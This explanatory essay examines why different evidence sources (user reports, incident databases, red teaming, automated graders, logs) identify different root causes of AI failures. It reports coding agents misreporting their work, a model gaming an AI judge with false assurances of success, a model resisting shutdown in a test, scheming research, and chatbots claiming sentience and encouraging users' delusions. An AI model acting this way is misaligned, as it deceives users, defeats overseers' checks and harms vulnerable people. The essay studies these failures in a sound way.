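# Why different evidence sources about AI failures point to different root causes

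## What a root cause is and how evidence selects failures

An AI failure is behaviour that the system's developer or user did not want, such as inventing a court case or deleting a file. After a failure, someone usually looks for the root cause to stop it from happening again. The evidence can come from users' complaints, testers who try to make the system fail, automatic tests, studies of the model's inner workings, or stored records of use. Investigators who start from different evidence often identify different causes, and in many of these cases none of them has made a mistake.

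A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands for a programmer. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug, and it edits two files and reports that all the tests pass, though it never ran them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found similar claims, in which the agent said an upload, test or deployment had succeeded and the next turn of the conversation showed that it had not. Of the 16,118 breakdowns catalogued in the study, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. Agents seem to invent actions outright less often than they misreport their work in other ways. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classified only 13 of 339 false or unsupported claims as misreported actions, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved,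 sometimes even when the edits were real and the tests passed.

### Where a cause can lie

The possible causes of the agent's claim that it had run the tests correspond to the stages in which developers build and run such a system. They first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, for example, lists a mix of public and proprietary data for a 2024 model. Such text presumably includes many summaries of finished programming work that end with a statement that the tests pass. A model that has learned this pattern may reproduce it whether or not any tests ran, in which case the cause is in the training data.

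Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. (OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* describes large-scale training of this kind, which teaches a model to reason in writing before it answers.) If the grader reads only the closing message and never checks the commands, a confident false report scores as well as a true one. Tang and colleagues suspect something similar, because developers can easily reward passing tests, while honest reporting is harder to measure. Their guess is based on a trend in which breakdowns per turn fell over time while the share that involved misreporting grew. Yang and colleagues cite a case where this kind of reward did affect training. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its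 scores from an AI judge without improving its accuracy. Rewards can also affect behavior far outside the tasks where the developer applied them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including outside the domains they had trained on.

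Training produces a large set of numbers, and the computations that use them are the model's internals. Two models could write the same false sentence for different internal reasons. One might no longer have an accurate internal record of which commands ran, while the other has one but writes a sentence that contradicts it. Halstead and Westover discuss models that claim to have completed tasks beyond their abilities. They name hallucination, a bias towards flattery and deliberate deception as possible causes, and note that it can be unclear which is responsible when a model does not write out its reasoning.

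The finished model runs on servers and inside a harness, the software that supplies its system prompt, tools, memory and settings. If a test command times out, the harness may give the model an empty result that looks like success. To save space, the harness may also drop the early part of a long session, including the record of which commands ran. The prompt may instruct the agent to finish only when all tests pass, without giving it a way to report that it could not run them. A server fault can garble the output of a sound model. The developer's decisions underlie all of this. For instance, the developer may ship the agent without a routine that compares its closing message with the commands it issued.

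Most of these could apply to a single incident. A model that tended to report success called a tool that timed out, and nobody had built a check. If any one of those conditions had been absent, the programmer might have received a true report.

### Why a cause needs a comparison

Philosophers have long discussed the idea that a cause is something whose absence would have made a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the best-known version, by David Lewis, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Language models complicate this definition in two ways.

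Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a false report on one run and a true one on the next. Lewis's definition of a cause for chancy events fits better here. Under that definition, something is a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. In practice, an investigator runs the system many times with the suspect element and many times without it, then compares how often the failure occurs. This experiment is called an ablation.

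Back-up causes are a harder problem. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds back only because the first fires. Without the first assassin, the dictator would still have died, because the second would have fired. Similarly, an engineer may repair the test tool that timed out and find that false reports continue at nearly the old rate, because the model has a trained habit of producing them even without a timeout. The engineer may then wrongly conclude that the tool played no part in the original incident.

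Even with these repairs, far too many things qualify as causes. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, observe that the sending of an email depends on the author's click, the electricity supply, the oxygen in the room and the Big Bang. People call one of these the cause, and their choice depends on what they regard as normal. In a story they discuss, lightning starts a forest fire. Forest rangers would name the lightning as the cause, but scientists watching from Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen scarce, would name the oxygen. Experiments support this general point, finding that people tend to single out whatever broke a rule or was statistically unusual. Two teams at an AI company could disagree for the same reason. An engineer who assumes that models overstate their success will blame the tool that timed out, while a researcher who assumes that tools time out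 will blame the reward.

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, so one event can have several true explanations. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, adds that people want different explanations because they are asking different questions, many of which have the form "why this rather than that?" A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when another drought-stricken country did not. The government's failure to store food might explain that. On Lipton's account, the explanation has to be a cause that made the difference, typically one present in the case at hand with no counterpart in the comparison case.

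A root cause is the condition whose removal would have prevented the failure, relative to a stated comparison. The agent invented a test run, but its predecessor, in the same harness and on the same task, did not. If the two models differ only in the reward that the developer used in training, the reward is the root cause relative to that comparison. A different comparison is between the user who saw the failure and a colleague who used the same model and didn't. The same reward was used to train the model for both users, so it can't explain the difference, and perhaps only the first user's test command timed out. Two people who don't state their comparisons can disagree about whether to blame the reward or the tool when both are right.

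Choosing the comparison takes care. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) repeats Lipton's requirement that the two cases share a largely similar history, so that the differences stand out. Comparing a new model in a new harness with an old model in an old harness leaves both the model and the harness as possible causes, and Lipton admits that his account does not yet handle cases with several differences at once. "Removal" is also ambiguous. Removing a reward could mean using no reinforcement learning at all or using a different reward, and the results might well differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a proposal by Schaffer that addresses this by specifying a contrast for both the cause and the effect: this cause rather than that alternative led to this effect rather than that one. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction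 Ambiguity?* describes a narrow comparison in which researchers clarified the instructions in a test where a model had resisted shutdown, and the resistance disappeared.

Some philosophers deny that explanation is really contrastive. Shan reviews the dispute in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, including the view that it is only about language. An investigator can leave the dispute open and still name a comparison, for the practical reason that it determines which experiment to run.

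### What hospitals learned about root causes

Hospitals have looked for root causes for decades, using a method they adopted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* describes the usual procedure as working backwards from a problem and repeatedly asking why, until the team reaches causes whose correction should keep the problem from recurring. One popular version is to ask "why" five times. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, says the technique's popularity is not based on evidence that it works.

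In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) first criticise the name, which implies that a single line leads to a single cause. They describe a cataract operation in which the patient received the wrong lens. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double-check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that stressed the surgeon's duty to select the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later another patient in the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of the literature on community mental health services, found root cause analysis dominant in over 80% of that literature, and the main complaint was still that it oversimplifies causation.

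Two of Peerally and colleagues' other observations apply to AI with little change. Investigators may settle on a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation does not think it can fix. Many parties also contribute to a bad outcome, and some of them, such as equipment suppliers, are outside the hospital's control. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model is in much the same position. It can quickly rewrite its prompt but cannot retrain the model, so it is tempted to blame the prompt.

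### Why the sources disagree

Most of what investigators know about AI failures comes from five kinds of evidence. A user report is an account of a failure by someone who encountered it while using the system. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. In an automated evaluation, software runs a test and scores it, often using another model as a grader to label outputs as failures or not. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. A deployment log is a record of what a system received and did in real use.

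These sources disagree partly because they contain different cases. Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only where the programmer objected in the conversation. They warn that this misses some kinds of failure more than others, because people complain when an agent ignores an instruction but may fix a small bug themselves without mentioning it. Yang and colleagues collected 339 claims from cases where a user challenged the agent and the agent then admitted the error, which favours errors that somebody noticed. To learn how common false claims are, they had to draw a separate random sample, in which 162 of 435 work reports (37.24%) contained at least one. Tests before release also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations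 had missed. The company then suspended access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

Evidence sources also give access to different layers of the system. The programmer knows what appeared on the screen. An engineer with the log can check whether the test command ran, but the log doesn't record the reward used to train the model months earlier. Tang and colleagues could not reliably infer a cause from the conversation in 26.85% of breakdowns, or in 48.17% of those involving misreported work. The causes they did assign deserve some caution, because two human annotators agreed on the cause 65% of the time, compared with 92% on whether the breakdown had visibly ended.

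More transcripts do not always help identify a root cause. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports on 16 models that ran for dozens to hundreds of hours each. The observers found many self-serving falsehoods but no case in which a model wrote down an intention to lie and then lied, and they declined to guess at intent. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended goal as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the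 coin. No number of recordings with the coin in its usual place would reveal this. To separate the grader's approval from the intended goal in language models, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, then observed whose preference the models followed.

Measurement error also differs from source to source. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), AI verifiers wrote tests for software that other agents had built, and the researchers counted 323 of those tests as invalid. They later found that their harness called every test function without arguments, which had broken 282 of the 323. Anyone who trusted the first count would have blamed the verifiers for a fault in the harness.

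A grader's rules can also build an assumed cause into the label. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, has sensible rules on the whole. It counts an accurately reported tool error as honest, and it does not treat a failed hidden test as proof of deception by itself. But if an agent claims that a check ran and the record shows that it did not, the grader must treat the claim as *knowingly* unsupported. An agent that lost track because its harness had deleted its record of what ran would get the same label as one that knew the check had not run.

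Results can look contradictory only because studies define failures differently. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a controlled test of coding agents, found that Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps, and it confirmed only 13 over-claims. That count and Yang and colleagues' 37.24% measure different things. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* counted only claims of completion that hidden tests contradicted, on set tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any statement that went beyond the agent's records, in whatever work people had brought to it.

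### How selection changes the picture

The effect of evidence sources holding different cases is easy to underestimate, so the example below illustrates it with invented numbers. It covers software faults, flattery (the model agrees with or praises the user against the facts) and concealed cheating (the model takes a forbidden shortcut and hides it).

| | Software faults | Flattery | Concealed cheating | Total |
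|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 conversations | 20 | 200 | 10 | 230 |
| Share of all failures | 9% | 87% | 4% | 100% |
| Chance that a user reports one | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected user reports | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Share of user reports | 80% | 16% | 4% | 100% |
| Chance that the red team surfaces one | 0% | 1% | 60% | |
| Expected red-team findings | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Share of red-team findings | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

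Users report crashes because crashes annoy them, and rarely report flattery because they tend to enjoy it. The red team looks for cheating. (Its catch rates here are a simplification, because a real red team creates its own cases instead of drawing them from users' conversations.) A manager who reads only the user reports will blame the harness and the servers, while one who reads only the red team's findings will suspect the reward signal or the model's internals. Neither would learn that flattery makes up 87% of all failures.

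In general, if there are *n* failures of a given kind and a source catches each with probability *p*, that kind's share of the source is its *n* × *p* divided by the sum of *n* × *p* over all kinds. Two kinds can be compared by the ratio of their *n* × *p* alone. Flattery outnumbers software faults ten to one, but users are fifty times as likely to report a software fault, so software faults lead by five to one in the reports. The users' figure for cheating, 4%, is right by luck, because their catch rate for cheating, 0.5%, is close to their average over all failures, about 0.54%.

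Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't change the shares. Ten million conversations would produce 125 user reports, and 80% would still be software faults. Pooling the sources doesn't correct the estimate either. User reports and red-team findings together give 9.25 expected cases, of which 65% are cheating, 24% flattery and 11% software faults. Triangulation, the study of one question with methods whose likely errors differ, has to involve more than adding up cases from different sources.

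An analyst who knew the catch rates could correct the distortion by dividing the number of reports of each failure by its catch rate. For example, 0.2 reports of flattery at a catch rate of 0.1% implies 200 cases. But the reports don't include the failures that nobody reported, so the analyst has to get the rate from another source, and the estimate is very sensitive to it. If the rate were 0.2%, the estimate would fall by half, to 100 cases.

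A random sample removes the need for a catch rate, but a grader still has to recognise each failure. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would be expected to contain 20 cases of flattery, 2 software faults and 1 case of cheating. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would add about 10 false cases to those 23. The sample would give a fair idea of how common flattery is, but the red team's collection would be far more useful for finding out why the model cheats, because the sample would contain only about one case.

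## User reports and incident databases

A failure becomes a user report only if someone notices it, judges it to be wrong, thinks it worth reporting and finds somewhere to send the report. Each of the users' catch rates in the invented example above is the product of the probabilities of these four steps. The table shows one set of probabilities that gives those rates.

| | Notices it | Judges it wrong | Thinks it worth reporting | Finds a channel | Chance of a report |
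|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Concealed cheating | 10% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Flattery | 10% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |

Each percentage applies only to the failures that got through the step before. Here people are equally willing and able to report all three kinds, so the whole difference comes from what they notice and object to. If the company doubled the chance of the last step by making its complaint form easier to find, it would receive twice as many reports of each kind, and their shares would stay the same.

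Some failures are invisible to the person they affect. A programmer who is wrongly told that the tests passed, and believes it, has no reason to complain until the code breaks. A loan applicant sees only their own refusal and can't tell whether the algorithm refuses people like them more often than others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study whose participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they did not know how other people had experienced it.

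Users see other failures but welcome them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might be disempowering people in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe signs more often than to conversations in general, so their feedback recorded satisfaction. Relatives can sometimes report problems that users don't. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analysed 185 reports, had a separate questionnaire for parents, siblings, partners and others close to the affected person. A sister may notice that her brother has stopped seeing friends while he is still delighted with the chatbot, although she probably knows much less than he does about what it wrote.

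People also keep quiet about failures they have recognised. An employee who used AI against company rules has a reason to hide it when the output turns out to be wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, expect this kind of underreporting in academic and workplace use. People who do want to complain often turn to social media, where failures tend to spread if they make a good post. Dai and colleagues compare the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after about a week of public complaints, with Reddit threads from around the same time about severe mental health crises, which led to no comparable action. They concede that the mental health problem was probably harder to fix, but they also suspect that long personal stories on Reddit were less convincing as evidence of a pattern than thousands of people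 posting similar screenshots.

### The study of 705 failures

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied failures reported by people who download open models and run or adapt them on their own machines. They began with all 5,302 issues (public reports and questions) on the official GitHub pages of three model families, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, up to April 2025. A search for words such as "error", "crash", "incorrect" and "unexpected" left 2,176. Two researchers read the titles and descriptions and removed feature requests, general questions and linked duplicates, leaving 1,180. They then read the remaining discussions in full and kept the 705 in which they could confirm a failure.

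Two annotators independently labelled the symptom and the cause of each failure. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The table below regroups the study's counts. Its "all" column also includes 35 cases in which the program froze or ran too slowly.

| Cause | All failures | Crashes | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure | 320 (45%) | 227 | 69 |
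| User configuration and usage | 181 (26%) | 104 | 70 |
| Bugs in the software | 101 (14%) | 35 | 63 |
| Data and input | 83 (12%) | 46 | 37 |
| Unknown | 20 (3%) | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 705 | 431 | 239 |

Environment faults were mostly incompatible versions of software libraries, along with memory shortages and trouble splitting a model across several processors. Configuration faults were wrong settings and incorrect calls to the model's functions. Most of the data faults came from quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The software bugs included 51 in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads. Yu and colleagues concluded that these users struggled mainly with the complexity of the environment, configuration and deployment rather than with flaws in the models.

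This is good evidence about the people in the sample. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website never encounters a library conflict, because the provider's engineers deal with it. Yu and colleagues argue that their findings are also relevant to closed models, because these run on much the same hardware and software. That may well be true of the problems the providers' engineers face, but their customers wouldn't necessarily report the same mix of problems.

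The sampling method also favoured software faults. Programmers use a model's GitHub page to discuss code, and few people would go there to complain that a model had flattered them. Such a complaint would enter the sample only if it contained one of the search words and the researchers could confirm the failure. A crash usually leaves an error message, but a slight bias in a model's answers may leave nothing an outsider could check.

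Crashes also prevent people from meeting other failures, since a user whose program stops at start-up never sees a bad answer. The study's comparison of successive models is consistent with this. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, crashes fell from 81.3% of reports to 61.8%, and wrong output rose from 14.0% to 29.4%. It would be easy to conclude that Llama's answers had got worse. But the total number of reports fell by 68%, so for every 14 reports of wrong output about Llama 2 there were only about 9 about Llama 3. The share doubled because the crashes went away faster. (The two models may also have had different numbers of users, which the counts don't correct for.)

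The list of causes is also a problem, because none of its main headings covers behaviour that a model learned in training. Yu and colleagues still assigned a cause to all 239 cases of wrong output, whereas Tang and colleagues could not infer a cause for over a quarter of the breakdowns in their coding sessions. Yu and colleagues built their categories from a random fifth of the reports, so a common complaint about learned behaviour should have led to a heading. But people in a GitHub discussion tend to identify a cause when somebody suggests a fix and it works. A maintainer can tell a user to upgrade a library, but nobody in the discussion can retrain the model to see whether that would also have helped. High agreement between annotators shows that they applied the list consistently, but it doesn't show that the list was complete.

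The study's conclusion that most of these failures had root causes outside the model is best supported as a comparison between users of the same model. Everyone who downloads the same release gets the same trained model, so if it works for one person and crashes for another, the cause must be something like their libraries, settings or hardware. The 705 reports provide very little evidence about whether a differently trained model would have produced fewer wrong answers.

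### Incident databases

Incident databases cover a much wider range of harms, and mostly rely on journalists to find them. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started in the hope that incident reporting would make AI safer, as it had done for aviation. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), members of the public can submit incidents and editors review them, but the material comes primarily from news and trade media. The OECD's monitor automatically collects AI-related news headlines from around the world.

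*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026. The database has a scheme for labelling technical causes, such as insufficient training data, but most entries contain only basic facts. Even if every entry were labelled, the labels would have to be based on public information. A news article about a chatbot's bad advice rarely includes the system prompt, and almost never the reward signal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect far more comprehensive data about their own systems, but that outsiders cannot examine data kept internal.

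Researchers have tried to work out causes from these entries anyway. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how Mylius used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports, and considers incident analysis still nascent. A model can suggest causes that fit an article, but it can't recover facts the journalist didn't have.

Li and colleagues hand-coded 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because it had no manual review and defined incidents more broadly. Two researchers recorded who was harmed, how, and every failure that had contributed, so an incident could have several causes. Problems in how people used the system appeared in 301 incidents (60%), problems in development and evaluation in 118, problems in design in 112, and problems in release in 9. The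 most common single cause was malicious use, with 198 incidents, many of them deepfakes made for fraud, political deception or sexual humiliation. Hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, contributed to 56.

The GitHub reports point to the environment, and the press reports point to malicious people. These findings are compatible because they cover mostly different problems. None of the 14 causes that Li and colleagues found covers an incompatible library, and no category in the GitHub study covers fraud. A deepfake that fools its victim may also have worked as its user intended. It is then an AI failure only if the developer did not want the system used that way.

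Li and colleagues acknowledge that press selection skews their counts. Journalists cover what is sensational or easy to understand, such as a faked video of a politician. Companies have little incentive to publicise the problems they find in their own data or safety testing. Harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, have no single event to report. These gaps could reverse the ranking of causes. Malicious uses outnumber hallucinations by about 3.5 to one in the data. Nobody seems to know how much more likely a malicious use is to reach the news, but if it were a hypothetical 100 times as likely, hallucinations would actually outnumber malicious uses by about 28 to one.

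The coding rules also affect which causes are recorded. Li and colleagues looked for the technical or human issue that contributed most directly to the harm, which tends to favour the last person involved over decisions a developer made a year earlier. They recorded a combination of causes when the harm needed more than one, as when lawyers submitted court cases that an AI had hallucinated and they had failed to check. Where an article did not reveal whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst case. They acknowledge that they often had too little information to establish what had caused a harm. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, which covered all kinds of AI and used language models to classify them, had found that most harms were not malicious and fell on the person using the system. In Li and colleagues' data, most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, and malicious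 use was the most common single cause, though it was present in only about 40% of incidents. They attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. That is plausible, but the change from language models to human coders could also have contributed.

One remedy is to get the information from the companies. The third draft of the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act committed signatories to giving authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis, as far as they could reconstruct them. These reports could include the logs and training details that news articles lack, but companies would then be investigating themselves and would face the same temptation as hospitals to choose convenient causes.

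### Proposals for better reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator or a charity.

The main precedent for user reports and incident databases is VAERS, the American system for reporting illness after vaccination. A single report proves little, because people also fall ill for other reasons. Officials therefore look for illnesses that appear in reports on a particular vaccine more often than expected. With the COVID-19 vaccines, doctors first noticed heart inflammation in individual patients, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the increased risk was largely confined to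 younger men.

Timing is probably the most valuable information that user reports provide about root causes. If reports triple from one week to the next and the catch rate *p* stays the same, failures have tripled, even if nobody knows *p*. If the jump follows an update, the update is a strong candidate for the root cause of the increase, but the reports can't show whether the problem was a new reward signal, a new prompt or something else that changed at the same time.

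The weak point is the assumption that *p* stays the same. A newspaper story about a failure can prompt people to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. Comparisons between groups have the same problem because some groups complain more readily than others. In a separate 2025 paper, Dai and other researchers address this by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates can vary. As reports come in, they test whether any group is over-represented, while controlling the chance of a false alarm. Their results may be wrong if reporting rates vary by more than the assumed limit.

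Third-party flaw disclosure, which Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025, focuses more on individual reports. An outsider who finds a flaw documents it on a structured form and discloses it, much as security researchers do with software bugs. Dai and colleagues would adopt much of this process, but they object that it does not require anyone to look for patterns across reports. Their example is the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply. Academics have found troubling trends in the complaints as a whole, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from these findings.

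The two proposals seem useful at different points in an investigation. A thousand one-line complaints can show when a failure began and whom it affects. To find out why it happens, an engineer has to reproduce it and then remove possible causes one at a time. A single report with the exact conversation, date and model version is more useful for this than all of those complaints.

Both have to cope with noise. In the GitHub study, the researchers discarded 68% of the 2,176 reports that matched a search word because they were questions, requests, duplicates, faults outside the study's scope or failures they couldn't confirm. They did this by hand, which would be impractical for a product with a billion users. Dai and colleagues also worry about organised campaigns, like the floods of hostile reviews that sometimes hit films and restaurants, and about too few people reporting. They regard both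 as partly empirical questions that would have to be settled in a working system.

Duplicate reports can show how many people a failure affected, even if they are a nuisance to an engineer who has already fixed the bug. Yu and colleagues removed linked duplicates, so their percentages describe distinct problems, and a fault that stopped a thousand people may count the same as one that stopped a single person. The AI Incident Database counts both incidents and the articles about them, but four articles about one incident may all repeat the same original story, and the number of articles reflects public interest more than how often the failure occurred. Ideally, an administrator would count independent experiences, which requires a way to distinguish a second victim from a second account of the first.

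False reports are hard to define because a user can misinterpret a real failure. For example, a user who reports that a chatbot has become conscious and is suffering is almost certainly wrong, and a reviewer might delete the report as nonsense. But the chatbot may have claimed to be conscious, which most developers would consider a failure. The reviewer can only find out by reading the conversation.

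### Users' accounts and their chats

A few studies have collected both users' accounts and their chats. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) paired a survey with automated analysis of the same users' conversations, because survey answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 237 of them also donated their chats. Only 11.8% of those surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using the service. But 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner", and 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship.

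Much of this gap comes from the questions, since someone who mainly wants entertainment can truthfully say so and still have one affectionate conversation. The people who donated chats may also differ from those who didn't. The 92.9% needs caution too, because the paper gives only 47.8% for donors who had not named companionship as their main use, and the two figures are hard to reconcile unless most donors had named it. The sources agreed better on well-being. Companionship use went with lower well-being by all three measures, though the study doesn't show whether chatbots made people unhappy or unhappy people sought them out.

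The closest comparison on actual harm concerns people who developed delusions while using chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did. A language model labelled the messages, and people checked a sample. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, so users who said that a chatbot had claimed to be alive were often reporting accurately. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with nine people, whose practical tasks turned into grand theories or emotional attachment, with strong encouragement from the chatbot.

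Moore and colleagues state that the interviews corroborate the logs, but they give no rate of agreement. They also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, and those may have been the cases in which a person's account and the record disagreed. The agreement among the remaining 19 therefore shows that such accounts can be accurate, but not how often they are.

The logs add the most evidence about who influenced whom. Many of the participants belonged to a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used chats from 19 people in the same project to test whether the chatbot influenced users or merely echoed delusions they would have developed anyway. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. The model fitted the conversations significantly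 worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, which suggests that the chatbot did more than echo.

But the user also strongly influenced the chatbot. At first, this influence was more than four times as large as the chatbot's influence on the user (5.68 against 1.25 in log-odds), but it faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's influence was larger. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. A user who remembers being led on and a company that blames the user would each be describing part of this. Neither would be likely to mention the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written, which is arguably the part a developer could do most about.

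These patterns in time do not establish causes. Removing a term from a statistical model provides much weaker evidence than removing the chatbot's encouragement from a real conversation, an experiment that Mehta and colleagues consider unethical. Something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could have affected what the user wrote throughout. The records were also incomplete. Moore and colleagues could not identify the chatbot model nine participants had used. Where a user had regenerated an answer or edited a message, they followed only one branch of the conversation. They also left out hidden messages, which users never see but can affect the chatbot's reply. An instruction in the harness that encouraged the chatbot to stay in character would therefore be missing from both the user's account and the log.

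## Red teaming

A red team tests many inputs and situations to try to make a system fail. The team may be made up of people, such as the experts who tested GPT-4o before its release, or AI auditors instructed to provoke misbehaviour. A successful attempt shows that the failure is possible under those conditions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof", for which one example is enough if others can reproduce it. They value it for finding problems nobody had thought to look for.

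The example is weaker evidence about the root cause. Testers usually keep the system fixed and vary the input, so they learn which inputs trigger the failure. But developers can't control what people type, so they are likely to take the input as given and ask why nothing stopped it. The answer will almost certainly be a missing or weak safeguard. The way a team records its findings can encourage this conclusion. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a scheme that Microsoft's red team developed for classifying system vulnerabilities. Someone who records a failure as a vulnerability has already partly assumed that a weakness in the system caused it.

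Testers also can't find a cause that is missing from their test. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook the software, people and organisations around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reports the same criticism and adds that teams sometimes ignore easier routes to the same harm. If a team tests a model directly, without the product's harness, every failure it finds will seem to be the model's fault. The team will miss failures caused by, for example, a tool that times out in the real product.

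When a failure looks intentional, people tend to blame the model's disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to act in a certain way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers had collected impressive anecdotes about signing chimpanzees, but when one researcher, Herb Terrace, documented every session with his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Red teams run a greater risk of unconsciously prompting the behavior they report, because their job is to prompt the model. Summerfield and colleagues recommend using control conditions and seriously considering mundane explanations. *Model Incrimination* gives confusion as an example, because a confused model can take the same action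 as a malicious one.

### What a clean result rules out

Successful attacks reveal little about how often a failure happens in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges this criticism of work that finds bad behaviour by searching for it. The number of successes also depends on the team's persistence. If an attack has probability *p* of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. A team that makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of at least one success, and a team that makes 400 attempts against the same system has about a 98% chance.

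*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a search that finds no failures limits the possible failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% bound of approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 failures per 100,000. The invented system in the first section's table failed less often, 230 times per 100,000 conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain no failures about one time in ten.

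The table below gives some of Kaur's figures for the chance that a faulty system produces a clean result. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True failures per 100,000 | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
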